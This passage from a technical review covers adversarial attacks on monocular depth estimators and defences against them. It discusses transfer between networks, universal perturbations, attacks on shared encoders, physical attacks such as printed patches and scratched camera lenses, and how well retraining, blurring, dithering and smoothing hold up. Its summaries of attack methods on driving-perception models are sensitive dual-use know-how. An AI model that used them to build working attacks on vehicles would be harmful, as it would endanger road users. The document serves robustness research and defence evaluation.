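Zhang and colleagues attacked each of their four KITTI networks, then fed the altered images to the other three. The table gives the results for MI-FGSM, the attack with momentum. The first number in each cell is the RMSE after an untargeted attack. The second is the average predicted distance of nearby cars, pedestrians and riders after a targeted attack meant to make them appear 100 m away. Both are in metres.

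| Perturbation made on | Tested on ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.22 / 20.8 | 4.42 / 20.6 | 4.17 / 20.8 | 4.70 / 21.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 32.37 / 72.4 | 11.60 / 27.4 | 16.70 / 35.5 | 9.63 / 25.6 |
| VGG-16 | 9.00 / 24.1 | 36.23 / 76.5 | 12.52 / 27.1 | 8.26 / 22.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 10.51 / 25.3 | 10.40 / 25.2 | 38.37 / 79.8 | 8.54 / 24.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 9.08 / 24.3 | 9.00 / 23.7 | 11.66 / 26.9 | 24.52 / 56.7 |

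Transfer was strongest from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, where the untargeted attack raised the RMSE from 4.17 to 16.70 m. For the other eleven pairs, the error rose to between 1.8 and 3 times its clean value. Targeted attacks transferred less well. Perturbations from ResNet-18 changed the predicted distance of objects from 20.8 to 35.5 m on ResNet-50, but the shift was no more than 7 m for any other pair. Averaged over the twelve pairs, a transferred untargeted attack added about 21 percent as much error as a direct attack on the same network, while a transferred targeted attack produced about 10 percent of the direct shift.

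Extra steps on the substitute network did not reliably improve transfer. Plain PGD was far stronger than FGSM on the substitute itself, but weaker on the target network in nine of the twelve pairs. A single FGSM step on ResNet-18 raised the RMSE of the other three networks to between 10.2 and 11.0 m, almost as high as ResNet-18's own. PGD often transfers worse probably because each new gradient follows finer details of the substitute's loss that other networks do not share. Momentum suppresses some of these details by averaging over several gradients, and it beat plain PGD in all twelve pairs.

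Some of the transferred error may not depend on gradients, because random noise of the same budget might also raise these networks' error. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing this.

### Why targeted attacks transfer less well

Let a be the gradient of the attacked network's loss and b the gradient of a second network's loss. To first order, a sign step computed from a changes the second loss by

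ε · Σ bᵢ · sign(aᵢ) = (2p − 1) · ε · Σ |bᵢ|,

where p is the share of Σ|bᵢ| that lies at input values where the two gradients have the same sign. If p is 0.5, the attack has no effect. If p is 0.6, it has 20 percent of the effect of a direct attack. In the earlier illustrative image, a direct attack could shift one depth by 7.4 m, so 20 percent would be about 1.5 m, compared with 0.012 m for random signs. Two networks therefore need only a weak resemblance for an attack on one to cause noticeable errors in the other.

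That resemblance is not enough for a targeted attack to succeed. Suppose the attacker wants to change a surface's predicted depth from 10 to 11 m. If the second network shows 20 percent of the effect, it predicts 10.2 m, and the relative error against the target falls only from 9.1 to 7.3 percent. If the perturbation instead pushes the prediction to 15 m, the error against the target rises to 36 percent. That 5 m change would count as a success in an untargeted study but not in a targeted one.

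This explains most of the apparent conflict. Wong and colleagues measured whether the predicted scene moved 5 or 10 percent closer or farther, as intended, but not how much other error their perturbations caused in a second network. Both studies found weak transfer for targeted attacks, which is where they overlap.

The budget probably explains some of the rest. Zhang and colleagues' budget was about three times the largest that Wong and colleagues used, which left more room for unintended errors. For targeted attacks, however, transfer between Monodepth and Monodepth2, which have similar designs and training losses, weakened as the budget grew. Wong and colleagues suspect that larger perturbations fit the attacked network too closely. Their perturbations did not transfer from either network to PackNet, which uses 3D convolutions, or from PackNet to either network.

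### One perturbation for several models

An attacker who has several candidate models can attack them together, most simply by adding their losses:

minimise ℓ(f₁(x + v), t₁) + ℓ(f₂(x + v), t₂),

where t₁ and t₂ are the target depth maps for the two networks. Wong and colleagues optimised one perturbation for both Monodepth and Monodepth2. At every budget, it worked as well on each network as a perturbation made for that network alone.

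If the two networks' gradients were unrelated, a shared perturbation should have had less effect on each network than a dedicated one. With a limit on Euclidean length and two perpendicular gradients of equal size, the best compromise gives each network 1/√2, or 71 percent, of the effect of a dedicated attack. A large budget could hide this loss, but the smallest budget, 0.002, was already too small to reach a 10 percent change of scale exactly. The result therefore supports Wong and colleagues' conclusion that the networks share some vulnerable directions. An attack on only one network isn't restricted to those directions, so its perturbation can still fail on the other.

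They also tried adding two perturbations, v₁ and v₂, that they had computed separately. In a linear approximation, the first network's depth map changes by J₁v₁ + J₁v₂, and the second term is small if v₂ does not transfer. The sum worked on both networks at a budget of 0.002, with almost no loss of strength. It became less effective at larger budgets, where the linear approximation is less accurate.

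Wong and colleagues suggest that a perturbation made for a collection of models might also work on models outside it. They did not test their shared perturbation on a third network, so this remains a conjecture for depth estimators.

### Attacks that only query the model

The Square attack is a random search for attackers who can run a model but cannot see its weights or find a good substitute. It changes randomly placed squares of the image by as much as the budget allows and keeps each change that increases the loss.

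Cheng and colleagues ran it against Monodepth2 with a budget of 0.1, changing only a car they had inserted into driving scenes. After 5,000 queries, the car's predicted depth changed by an average of 0.924 m. PGD and APGD, which use the gradient, each changed it by more than 10 m at the same budget.

A query gives the loss for only one altered image. To measure all the slopes that backpropagation finds in a single pass, an attacker would have to change one value at a time, which takes 368,640 queries for a 640 by 192 colour image. Random search avoids this, but it still has to find a good combination of very many changes. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the black-box attack performs poorly on depth estimation. They tested only one attack with one query limit, so a more efficient search might do better.

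Queries are more useful when the attacker has only a few numbers to choose. Kusakabe and colleagues could use an evolutionary search because they were choosing a pattern of projected light rather than a separate change for every pixel.

### Attacks on a shared encoder

Many current depth estimators build on a public encoder such as DINOv2, which can also serve other tasks with a different head. An attacker who knows the encoder but not the head can still disturb the features that the head receives.

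Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, maximise the distance between the clean and the perturbed features,

‖f(x + v) − f(x)‖₂,

where f is now the encoder. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, change the direction of the features instead. They minimise

cos(z − μ, z₀ − μ),

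where z₀ and z are the clean and the perturbed features and μ is the average over a set of training images. Subtracting the average matters because some encoders' features are not centred on zero. For example, the feature lists (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, although they differ completely in the only number that varies. After subtracting the average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1.

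Both losses have a zero gradient at the unaltered image, as do the depth losses that use the clean prediction as their reference. Kowalczuk and colleagues add random noise at the start. Pulfer and colleagues' published algorithm starts from the original image, so in exact arithmetic it would never change the image, though rounding errors may be enough to start the changes.

Pulfer and colleagues kept the average size of their perturbations to a PSNR of 40 dB and measured the effect on these tasks:

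| Task | Model | Measure | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | DINOv2 ViT-S | accuracy, % | 96.3 | 0.1 |
| Segmentation | DINOv2 ViT-S | mean overlap, % | 81.4 | 11.6 |
| Image retrieval, easy queries | DINOv2 ViT-S | mean average precision, % | 82.1 | 0.6 |
| Classification without task training | CLIP | accuracy, % | 55.95 | 0.03 |
| Captioning | PaliGemma | CIDEr score | 131.4 | 16.4 |
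| Yes/no questions | PaliGemma | accuracy, % | 95.9 | 76.0 |
| Questions about numbers | PaliGemma | accuracy, % | 72.5 | 38.7 |
| Other questions | PaliGemma | accuracy, % | 76.9 | 41.6 |

They also show distorted results from Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, but give no score for it. The feature attack harms a wider range of tasks than a task-specific attack. It ruined both segmentation and classification, while an attack aimed at the segmentation head lowered classification accuracy only to 40.6 percent.

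They did not test depth estimation. Kowalczuk and colleagues did, as did *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, both on NYUv2 with a budget of 8/255. The attention attack minimises the overlap between the clean and the perturbed attention, so that the encoder combines information from different patches than it would for the clean image. The table gives the RMSE in metres for both attacks and for a direct attack on the depth output.

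| Encoder | Clean | Feature attack | Attention attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 0.49 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 2.60 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.46 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.74 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 1.28 | – | 1.79 |

The feature attack roughly doubled or tripled the error without using the depth head. It added 36 to 57 percent as much error as the direct attack did. The gap may be larger for a well-run direct attack, because Belousov and colleagues reached an error of 6.41 m on a ViT-S/14 encoder with a smaller budget.

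These results also qualify the claim that attention is the better target for depth. The attention paper's feature attack reached only 1.44 and 1.07 m on the two DINOv2 encoders, but Kowalczuk and colleagues' feature attack did about as well as the attention attack. The attention paper's weaker result may come from its implementation. Its printed feature loss minimises the distance to the original features, which would keep them close to the original, although the text describes the opposite aim.

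On segmentation, Kowalczuk and colleagues' feature attack was about as strong as a direct one. A simple model of the head suggests why depth is different. If the head computes each depth as w·z plus a constant, a change Δz in the features changes the depth by

w · Δz = ‖w‖ · ‖Δz‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Δz. The feature attack makes Δz long but has no information about w, so much of the change may lie in directions that do not affect depth. A segmentation label is wrong as soon as any other class gets the highest score, and there are many directions in which that can happen.

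### Other encoders and fine-tuned copies

Pulfer and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer among 18 encoders, using classification and segmentation. Transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern. It was most likely between encoders of different sizes trained with the same method, but even then it was not reliable.

Retraining all of an encoder's weights made it much less vulnerable to perturbations made on the public version. When Pulfer and colleagues adapted DINOv2 to a classification task with LoRA, which trains small additions to the original weights without changing them, these perturbations still cut accuracy to 10.4 percent. Accuracy under the same attack was 92.4 percent when they retrained all the weights instead. Two other encoders gave similar results, with accuracies of 84.5 and 87.3 percent after full retraining.

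Perturbations made on the original DINOv2 may therefore have little effect on Depth Anything V2 and MoGe, which use further-trained versions of it. This is an inference from classification results. Even if it holds, the further training would not protect either model from an attacker who downloads that model's weights.

### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation removes the wait for a new computation on each frame. The attacker computes it once, on a set of N training images, by solving

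maximise (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ + v), yᵢ) while keeping v within the budget.

Zhang and colleagues approximate the solution in four steps:

1. Start with a random perturbation δ.
2. Take a small batch of training images and alter them with several sign steps that raise the batch's average loss.
3. Average the changes over the batch to get δ_B.
4. Replace δ with δ + γ·δ_B, where γ is a learning rate, and continue with the next batch.

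Averaging keeps the changes that help on many images and cancels the others. If the attack raises a pixel value by 16 steps in six images out of ten and lowers it by 16 in the other four, the average change is only +3.2. Consistent changes add up over many batches. The published algorithm does not clip δ after the last step, so an implementation must add that clipping to keep δ within the budget. The algorithm also starts each batch from clean images without adding the current δ, so it cannot concentrate on the images where δ still fails.

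Zhang and colleagues made two passes over 17,913 training images and tested the result on all 6,852 validation images. They then added a second loss from a separate segmentation network. This loss pushes the network's prediction for each pixel towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The program divides each loss's gradient by its size, so that neither dominates, and gives the two equal weight. The table shows the depth RMSE in metres, with the depth loss alone before the arrow and with both losses after it.

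| Update rule | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.97 → 6.69 | 6.78 → 8.10 | 6.18 → 8.20 |
| PGD | 6.11 → 5.57 | 6.88 → 6.02 | 6.46 → 5.86 |
| MI-FGSM | 7.17 → 9.38 | 7.50 → 8.58 | 7.26 → 9.76 |

Adding the segmentation loss to the attack with momentum raised ResNet-18's error from 7.17 to 9.38 m. Zhang and colleagues suggest that information about object classes complements the depth loss, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the same addition weakened plain PGD on all three networks.

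Attacks on ResNet-50 were weaker when the perturbation was not tailored to the image than when it was made on a different network. The best universal perturbation, made with ResNet-50's own gradients, raised its error to 9.76 m. Perturbations made for each image on one of the other three networks raised it to between 11.66 and 16.70 m.

Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, train a second neural network to produce the universal perturbation. This generator receives random noise and outputs a pattern α, which the attacker multiplies by a strength η and adds to every image. Its loss acts on the depth network's internal features. At each of most layers, the training program multiplies the clean activations by the attacked ones to get F, then minimises

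Σ W · log(1 + E[F²] − E[F]²),

where the sum runs over the layers, E is an average over the layer and W is the layer's weight. The expression E[F²] − E[F]² is the variance of F. Reducing it lowers the strongest activations and raises the weaker ones, which leaves the decoder with less information about the scene.

The pattern's strength, η, had a large effect. Across six networks on KITTI, the RMSE rose by 1 to 3 percent at η = 0.01, by 25 to 101 percent at 0.05, and by 75 to 234 percent at 0.1. When Mathew and colleagues applied a pattern made for one network to another at η = 0.05, the error rose by just 2 to 18 percent. An attacker who has neither the model nor the image can therefore still cause some error, but in these tests it was small.

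### Why a pixel-exact perturbation fails in front of a camera

An attacker still has to insert a universal perturbation into the image file or the camera's data stream. One outside the device can only change the scene, the light or the lens.

A perturbation loses most of its precision when it is printed on an object and viewed by a camera. With a focal length of 700 pixels, one image pixel covers 1.4 cm of a surface 10 m away and 2.9 cm at 20 m. If the printed pattern matches the pixel grid at 10 m, each pixel at 20 m averages four of its elements. For a pattern of random signs, this halves the typical size of the change, and the remaining signs no longer match the gradient. Turning the object or moving the camera also shifts the pattern relative to the grid. Inexact printed colours, the lens, sensor noise, automatic exposure and compression change the image too, and these changes can easily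 be larger than the perturbation.

Even mild processing of a digital image can remove most of the pattern's effect. In tests by Belousov and colleagues, JPEG compression cut the depth error under PGD from 6.41 to 1.41 m. Blurring cut it to 0.74 m, close to the 0.68 m error on blurred clean images. An attacker can prepare for such changes by averaging the gradient over randomly transformed copies of the image, as SIA does. SIA still caused an error of 3.62 m after JPEG compression, but blurring reduced it to 0.92 m.

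Physical attacks use the same idea on a larger scale. The attacker simulates many distances, angles and lighting conditions and looks for a pattern p that works on average:

maximise the average over t of L(f(t(x, p))),

where t is one simulated way of photographing the scene x with the pattern in it. A pattern that survives all these conditions needs large, strong shapes, so the attacker usually gives up invisibility and limits the pattern's area instead. Mathew and colleagues, for example, rotated and scaled their patches at random during training. A patch of 72 by 72 pixels, about 1 percent of a KITTI image, raised the RMSE of their six networks by 13 to 43 percent. They pasted these patches into the images digitally, so the figures do not include losses from printing or the camera.

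### Patches, textures, light and scratches

Researchers have since caused large errors with real cameras or realistic simulations of objects. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier results. Printed patches on a vehicle caused average depth errors above 6 m in real driving video. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues published textures that cover a 3D model of a vehicle. These textures caused errors beyond 10 m and worked across vehicle types, viewpoints and weather. Another attack disguises the patch as a road marking, so the attacker does not have to touch the target vehicle.

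In December 2025, Kusakabe and colleagues used projected light to make parts of real objects disappear. Projected light leaves no lasting trace, but the projector has to be present and running during the attack.

Modifying the camera itself avoids some viewpoint problems. A translucent sticker on the lens puts the same pattern in every frame, much like a universal perturbation, and researchers have used such stickers against classifiers and object detectors. He et al. instead use a small scratch on the lens or its protective cover. A bright, compact light shining through the scratch produces a streak in the image. If the light is a vehicle's headlight or a reflection from its bodywork, the streak moves with the vehicle and can disturb the vehicle's predicted depth.

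The attacker queries a substitute model in advance, without using gradients, to find one scratch geometry that works over a sequence of frames. On the driving dataset nuScenes, the attack made vehicles appear up to 32 percent closer or 36 percent farther away. Scratched acrylic and glass covers also caused substantial depth errors on a real camera. The scratch worked on unseen scenes and vehicles if the vehicles appeared in a similar part of the image. The image looks normal without a suitable light source, so an inspection in dull daylight could easily miss the damage.

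## Defences and how well they hold

A defence can change the network, the image it receives or the way it combines its features. Any of these changes may stop an existing perturbation from working because the attacker computed it for a different system. A defence therefore needs to be tested against new perturbations computed for the defended system.

### Recomputing the attack

Let T be the defender's processing step and f the network behind it. An attacker who knows about both solves

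maximise L(f(T(x + v)), y) while keeping v within the budget.

This is an adaptive attack. Researchers who reuse a perturbation made for f alone are measuring how well it transfers, and perturbations transfer poorly even between undefended depth networks.

In their 2024 paper, Cheng and colleagues tested retrained versions of Monodepth2 against perturbations made for the original network and perturbations made for the retrained one. Both attacks could change up to a tenth of a car's pixels. On one version, the reused perturbations changed the car's predicted depth by 0.55 m, while the new ones changed it by 0.94 m. On another version, both changed it by 0.25 m. Reusing perturbations can therefore make a defence look much better than it is, but it doesn't always. It did for Hu and Okatani's saliency mask, which nearly stopped a reused attack but failed against one that also targeted the mask.

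Hu and Okatani also retrained their indoor network to resist attacks. The RMSE fell from 1.792 to 0.677 m on attacked images but rose from 0.555 to 0.682 m on clean ones. However, they had made the attacked images for the original network. The retrained network did slightly better on these images than on clean ones, so they were practically no longer adversarial for it. The result doesn't show how well the retrained network would perform under a new attack.

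The attacker's method depends on the transformation T. If T is smooth, such as a blur, the attacker can backpropagate through it exactly. If T rounds pixel values, its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker has to substitute an approximate one. If T is random, the attacker can average the gradient over several draws.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low error on the training photographs. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low error on the worst image within the budget around each photograph:

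minimise over θ the average of [maximum over v of L(f_θ(x + v), y)].

Adversarial training computes an attack on the network's current weights for each batch, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. With ten attack steps, a batch takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. Training has to recompute the attack as the weights change, or the network will learn to resist only a fixed set of patterns.

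Nguyen and Raff describe earlier work that reduced the computation by replacing the inner maximum with a first-order estimate, the budget times the size of the output's gradient. They also point out that a regression network with a constant output would be perfectly robust but useless, so training must leave some sensitivity to the input. A depth estimator may need to detect a grey pole that differs from the road behind it by only a few brightness steps.

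Wong and colleagues retrained Monodepth2 on perturbations that made whole scenes appear 5 or 10 percent closer or farther. Their loss was the relative difference between the depth maps predicted for the perturbed and original photographs, so they needed no measured depth. After retraining, perturbations with a budget of 0.02 still brought the prediction to within about 5 percent of a target depth map 10 percent closer or farther, compared with about 0.5 percent without retraining. A network that ignored the perturbations would have stayed 9 to 11 percent away, so retraining blocked only about half of the change.

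Wong and colleagues do not state whether they recomputed the attack for the retrained network. If they did, the test was fair and the defence is weak. If they reused the old perturbations, the defence is even weaker than it looks, because the network was still half fooled by the kind of perturbations it had trained on. The training was probably not a true min-max procedure. It took about four hours on a GTX 1080, enough time for only about 1,200 of their 500-step attacks, so they must have computed the training perturbations beforehand.

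### Training on synthesised views

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, computed new attacks during training and used the geometry of two views in place of measured depth. Each round has four steps:

1. Take two views of a street from slightly different camera positions and paste a flat picture of a car into both, at a random distance of 5 to 10 m and a random angle of up to 30 degrees.
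2. Perturb the car in the first view so that the network overestimates its distance.
3. Predict a depth map from the perturbed view.
4. Use that depth map to rebuild the clean first view from the clean second view, and adjust the weights to reduce the mismatch.

The two cameras in KITTI are 0.54 m apart. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 10 m away shifts by 700 × 0.54/10, or about 38 pixels, between the views. A car 20 m away shifts by about 19 pixels. If the attack changes the predicted distance from 10 to 20 m, the program copies the car's pixels from positions that are off by 19 pixels, and the rebuilt car does not match the real one. Neither of the compared images contains the perturbation, so the mismatch comes from the wrong depth, not the noise itself.

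The main version of the method trains on perturbations that can change up to a tenth of the car's pixels by any amount, much like a printed patch. A second version trains on PGD perturbations with a budget of 0.1. The researchers attacked each trained network separately. The table gives the average change in predicted depth, in metres, for Monodepth2.

| Attack on the car | Original network | Trained on patch-like changes | Trained on PGD |
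|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 0.05 | 4.74 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| PGD, budget 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 | 3.81 |
| APGD, budget 0.1 | 10.22 | 0.93 | – |
| A tenth of the pixels, any amount | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.82 |

The 2024 paper states that attacks with a budget of 0.1 caused an error of less than 1 m on the hardened models, compared with more than 10 m on the original. This claim holds only for APGD on the version trained with patch-like changes. PGD changed the same network's predictions by 1.53 m, and a defence should be judged by its result against the strongest attack. Even so, the training removed 87 percent of PGD's effect.

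Two checks suggest that the improvement is real and doesn't come from making the gradient useless to the attacker. Against a defence that does that, an attack that works without gradients often does better than PGD, but here the query-based Square attack changed the hardened network's predictions by only 0.42 m. The error under PGD also kept growing with the budget, as it should if the attack is working properly.

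The test was still limited because PGD ran for only ten steps. It also perturbed only the inserted car, so the figures do not show how the network would respond to a perturbation of the whole photograph. The attack used in training only made objects appear farther away, so the network might be less robust to an attack that makes a car appear closer.

The training also worked best for the car it had used, a black SUV. When the attacker could change a tenth of an object's pixels, the error was 0.25 m for the black SUV, 0.65 m for a blue sedan, and between 1.4 and 1.6 m for a white sedan, a grey SUV and a traffic barrier. The original network's errors on these five objects were between 4.3 and 6.4 m. Training on more kinds of object might close some of this gap.

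Cheng and colleagues compared the reconstruction loss with other training methods that don't need measured depth. When they used the original network's predictions on clean images as labels, the retrained network's error under PGD at a budget of 0.1 was 2.53 m. Measured depth labels lowered this only to 2.44 m, so a lack of real labels was not the main problem. A contrastive method, which trains the encoder to produce similar features for clean and perturbed images, did much worse. When it was combined with patch-like perturbations, its error was larger than the original network's.

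The reconstruction method had little effect on clean accuracy. The average absolute error on KITTI rose from 2.125 to 2.16 m and the RMSE from 4.63 to 4.82 m. Fine-tuning took about 10 hours on one professional graphics card. Training from scratch took about 70 hours and made the model more robust, but it raised the average clean error to 2.47 m.

### Blurring the image

A blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of its neighbours. Belousov and colleagues used a 9 by 9 Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. If a perturbation's signs vary at random from pixel to pixel, this filter reduces its typical size to about 12 percent of the original, so a change of 3 brightness steps becomes about 0.4. The filter barely changes a perturbation that keeps the same sign over a large area.

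An attacker who includes the blur in the calculation will find such smooth patterns automatically. Write B for the blur and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the blurred image. Away from the image border, the gradient with respect to the original pixels is Bg, a blurred version of g, and the largest first-order gain is

ε · Σ |(Bg)ᵢ|.

The gain with a blur cannot exceed the gain without one, ε · Σ |gᵢ|, because the filter's weights are positive and add up to one. The blur therefore weakens the attack, but blocks it completely only if the positive and negative parts of g cancel everywhere.

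In Wong and colleagues' test with blurring, an attack with a budget of 0.02 brought the prediction to about 3 percent from its target, which was to make the scene appear 10 percent closer or farther. Without blurring, the attack came about as close with a budget of 0.002, so an attacker could make up for the blur with a budget ten times as large. Blurring protected the network about as well as retraining at 0.002, but retraining was clearly better at larger budgets. As with retraining, Wong and colleagues do not state whether they recomputed the attack with the blur in place.

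### Dithering the image

Dithering imitates many shades with a few. With three levels per colour, assumed to be equally spaced, each value becomes 0, 0.5 or 1. The Floyd–Steinberg method goes through the image row by row, rounds each value to the nearest level and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels it has not yet processed. A plain area with a value of 0.4, for example, becomes a pattern in which about four pixels in five are 0.5 and the rest are 0. This preserves the area's average brightness but changes the exact pixel values.

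Belousov and colleagues placed this step in front of their DINOv2 depth network without retraining it. The table gives RMSE in metres on NYUv2 at their budget of 3/255. SIA is the attack designed to survive image processing.

| Processing | Clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 6.41 | 4.11 |
| Blur | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Dithering, 2 levels | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
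| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Dithering, 4 levels | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.24 |
| Dithering, 8 levels | 0.52 | 0.98 | 2.90 |
| Strong diffusion denoising | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Without a blur, dithering worked best with three levels. Two levels destroyed too much of the photograph, and eight let much of the perturbation through. Adding a blur to three-level dithering helped against SIA but raised the error on clean images by 0.09 m. Diffusion denoising, which uses an image generator to clean the picture, left the error high in every case, almost regardless of the attack.

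SIA is designed for image processing in general rather than dithering, so Belousov and colleagues built an adaptive attack that quantises the image during the attack. It uses a straight-through estimator, which rounds normally in the forward pass but ignores the rounding in the backward pass so that the gradient can reach the pixels. They tried five different numbers of quantisation levels, quantising either at every step or with a probability of one half, and reported the worst result for the defender.

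These adaptive tests include depth estimation. With three-level dithering, the RMSE rose from 0.87 to 0.96 m under SIA and from 0.64 to 0.67 m under PGD. With four levels, it rose from 1.24 to 1.40 m under SIA. With three levels and a blur, it barely changed, going from 0.80 to 0.79 m.

There is good reason to doubt that this was the strongest possible attack. An attacker who knows the defence can always ignore that knowledge, so the best adaptive attack should never do less damage than the ordinary one, but the adaptive attack tested here sometimes did. In a classification test without a defence, SIA normally reduced accuracy to 0.39 percent, but when the attack quantised at every step, accuracy stayed at 91.61 percent. Belousov and colleagues attribute this to the approximate gradient. Plain rounding may add to the problem. With levels 0.5 apart, a change of 3/255 can push only about 5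 percent of evenly spread pixel values across a rounding threshold, so the perturbation hardly changes the attacker's forward pass.

As Belousov and colleagues describe it, the attack also left out the blur. Their results for dithering with a blur and for blur alone hardly changed, but neither is a full adaptive test. A stronger attack would run the complete defence in the forward pass, backpropagate exactly through the blur and use the approximation only for the dithering. It could favour smooth patterns, since dithering preserves average brightness and a blur preserves gradual changes across the image. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier warning that defences which transform the input rely largely on hiding useful gradients, and the adaptive attack here was too weak to rule that out.

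### Averaging features over shifted copies

In October 2025, Lao and colleagues proposed a defence that averages the network's features instead of the image's pixels. They call it stochastic resonance, after a technique in signal processing that adds noise to recover detail lost in rounding. For shifts g₁ to g_N, it computes

(1/N) Σ A_i φ(g_i x),

where φ is the encoder and A_i moves the features back to line up with the original photograph. The shifts cover every whole-pixel movement of up to d pixels in each direction, which gives N = (2d + 1)² copies. A shift of up to three pixels requires 49.

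For a vision transformer, the defence enlarges each copy's coarse feature grid to the image's resolution, undoes the shift, averages the grids and shrinks the result back to the original grid size. The depth head then runs as usual. Features of the real scene should line up and remain after averaging, while errors from the perturbation should differ between copies and cancel. If those errors were uncorrelated, averaging N copies would reduce their typical size by a factor of √N, or 7 for 49 copies.

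Lao and colleagues' own measurements suggest a smaller reduction. In an image classifier under an adaptive attack, the average correlation between the errors was 0.36 in the last block. If the errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, averaging reduces their typical size to

√[(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N]

of the original. With 49 copies and a correlation of 0.36, that is 61 percent, compared with 14 percent for uncorrelated errors.

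The depth results on NYUv2 were modest for most measures. The attack was PGD with ten steps and a budget of 8/255.

| Encoder | Measure | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | RMSE (m) | 0.396 | 0.645 | 0.564 |
| | Absolute relative error | 0.100 | 0.168 | 0.155 |
| | Squared relative error | 0.061 | 0.383 | 0.163 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | RMSE (m) | 0.373 | 0.588 | 0.573 |
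| | Absolute relative error | 0.093 | 0.163 | 0.159 |
| | Squared relative error | 0.054 | 0.236 | 0.150 |

Averaging removed 32.5 percent of the added RMSE for the smaller encoder but only 7 percent for the larger one. The 68.3 percent recovery in the abstract is for squared relative error, which is the squared error divided by the reference depth. This measure gives extra weight to large mistakes on near surfaces, so averaging may have removed some of the worst errors while leaving most of the map nearly as wrong as before.

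Lao and colleagues report adaptive attacks for classification but not for depth. On one adversarially trained classifier, averaging over shifted copies raised accuracy under a 100-step attack from 46.4 to 55.2 percent. When the attacker included all the shifted copies in the gradient, accuracy was 52.4 percent, so about two thirds of the gain remained. It is unknown whether as much would remain for a depth map. Their short attack on depth did little damage even without a defence.

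They also argue that the memory an adaptive attack needs protects the user, because it rises from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes for one small image. This protection is weak because the card that Cheng and colleagues used for training has 48 gigabytes, and an attacker could also backpropagate through the copies one at a time.

### What a guarantee would promise

Every result so far comes from tests against particular attacks, and a better attack might do more damage. A certified bound would guarantee a limit on the damage from any perturbation up to a given size.

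Some bounds use a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the size of the perturbation. Nguyen and Raff explain that such a constant directly limits what any attack can achieve. It is difficult to prove a small enough K for a deep network. If each of 20 layers can at most double a change, multiplying the layers' limits gives a K of about a million, even if the network never amplifies a real perturbation by nearly that much.

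Nguyen and Raff noted in 2018 that the provable defences of the time required a classifier's answer not to change at all, and they saw no obvious way to adapt them to regression. For depth, the natural guarantee is a range at each pixel, for example that a car's predicted distance will stay between 9 and 12 m.

Randomised smoothing can give such a range without examining the layers. The defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and averages the predictions. Suppose that the network's output always lies between 0 and M metres and that the average at one pixel is p. By a standard result, any perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most r keeps that average between

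M · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p/M) − r/σ) and M · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p/M) + r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For M = 80 m and p = 10 m, a perturbation a fifth as long as σ can move the average only to between 7.1 and 13.7 m. If r equals σ, the range widens to between 1.3 and 35 m.

The median of the noisy predictions often gives a tighter range. If r equals σ, the median under attack must stay between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy predictions for the clean image. If those percentiles are 9 and 12 m, no perturbation of that length can move the median outside that range. The defender estimates the percentiles from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

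Smoothing of this kind gives a weak guarantee against perturbations that cover the whole image, because their Euclidean length r grows with the number of pixels. Changing all 368,640 values of a 640 by 192 colour image by 0.02 gives r = 0.02 × 607, or about 12. Even with noise of σ = 0.25, or 64 brightness steps, r/σ would be 49, and the guaranteed range would cover practically everything from 0 to 80 m. To keep r no larger than this σ, the attacker could change each value by only about 0.0004, a tenth of a brightness step. The guarantee could be stronger against a perturbation confined to a few pixels.

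None of the depth defences described above has a certified bound. Lao and colleagues used randomised smoothing as a practical defence for a stereo network, but did not calculate a guarantee. Under PGD with a budget of 0.005, smoothing reduced the average disparity error from 64 to 11 pixels, while their own method reduced it to 18. With a budget of 0.02, the error was still 149 pixels with smoothing, compared with 78 for their method.

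### Accuracy, cost and strength of test

| Defence | Clean error, before and after | Extra computing | Test on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on synthesised views | RMSE 4.63 → 4.82 m (KITTI) | 10 hours of fine-tuning, none in use | Recomputed attack, ten steps, one object |
| Hu and Okatani's retraining | RMSE 0.555 → 0.682 m (NYUv2) | Retraining, none in use | Attack made for the original network |
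| Wong and colleagues' retraining | Not reported | 4 hours, plus making the perturbations | Unclear whether they recomputed the attack |
| Blur | RMSE 0.55 → 0.68 m (NYUv2) | One filter per image | Adaptive attack left out the blur |
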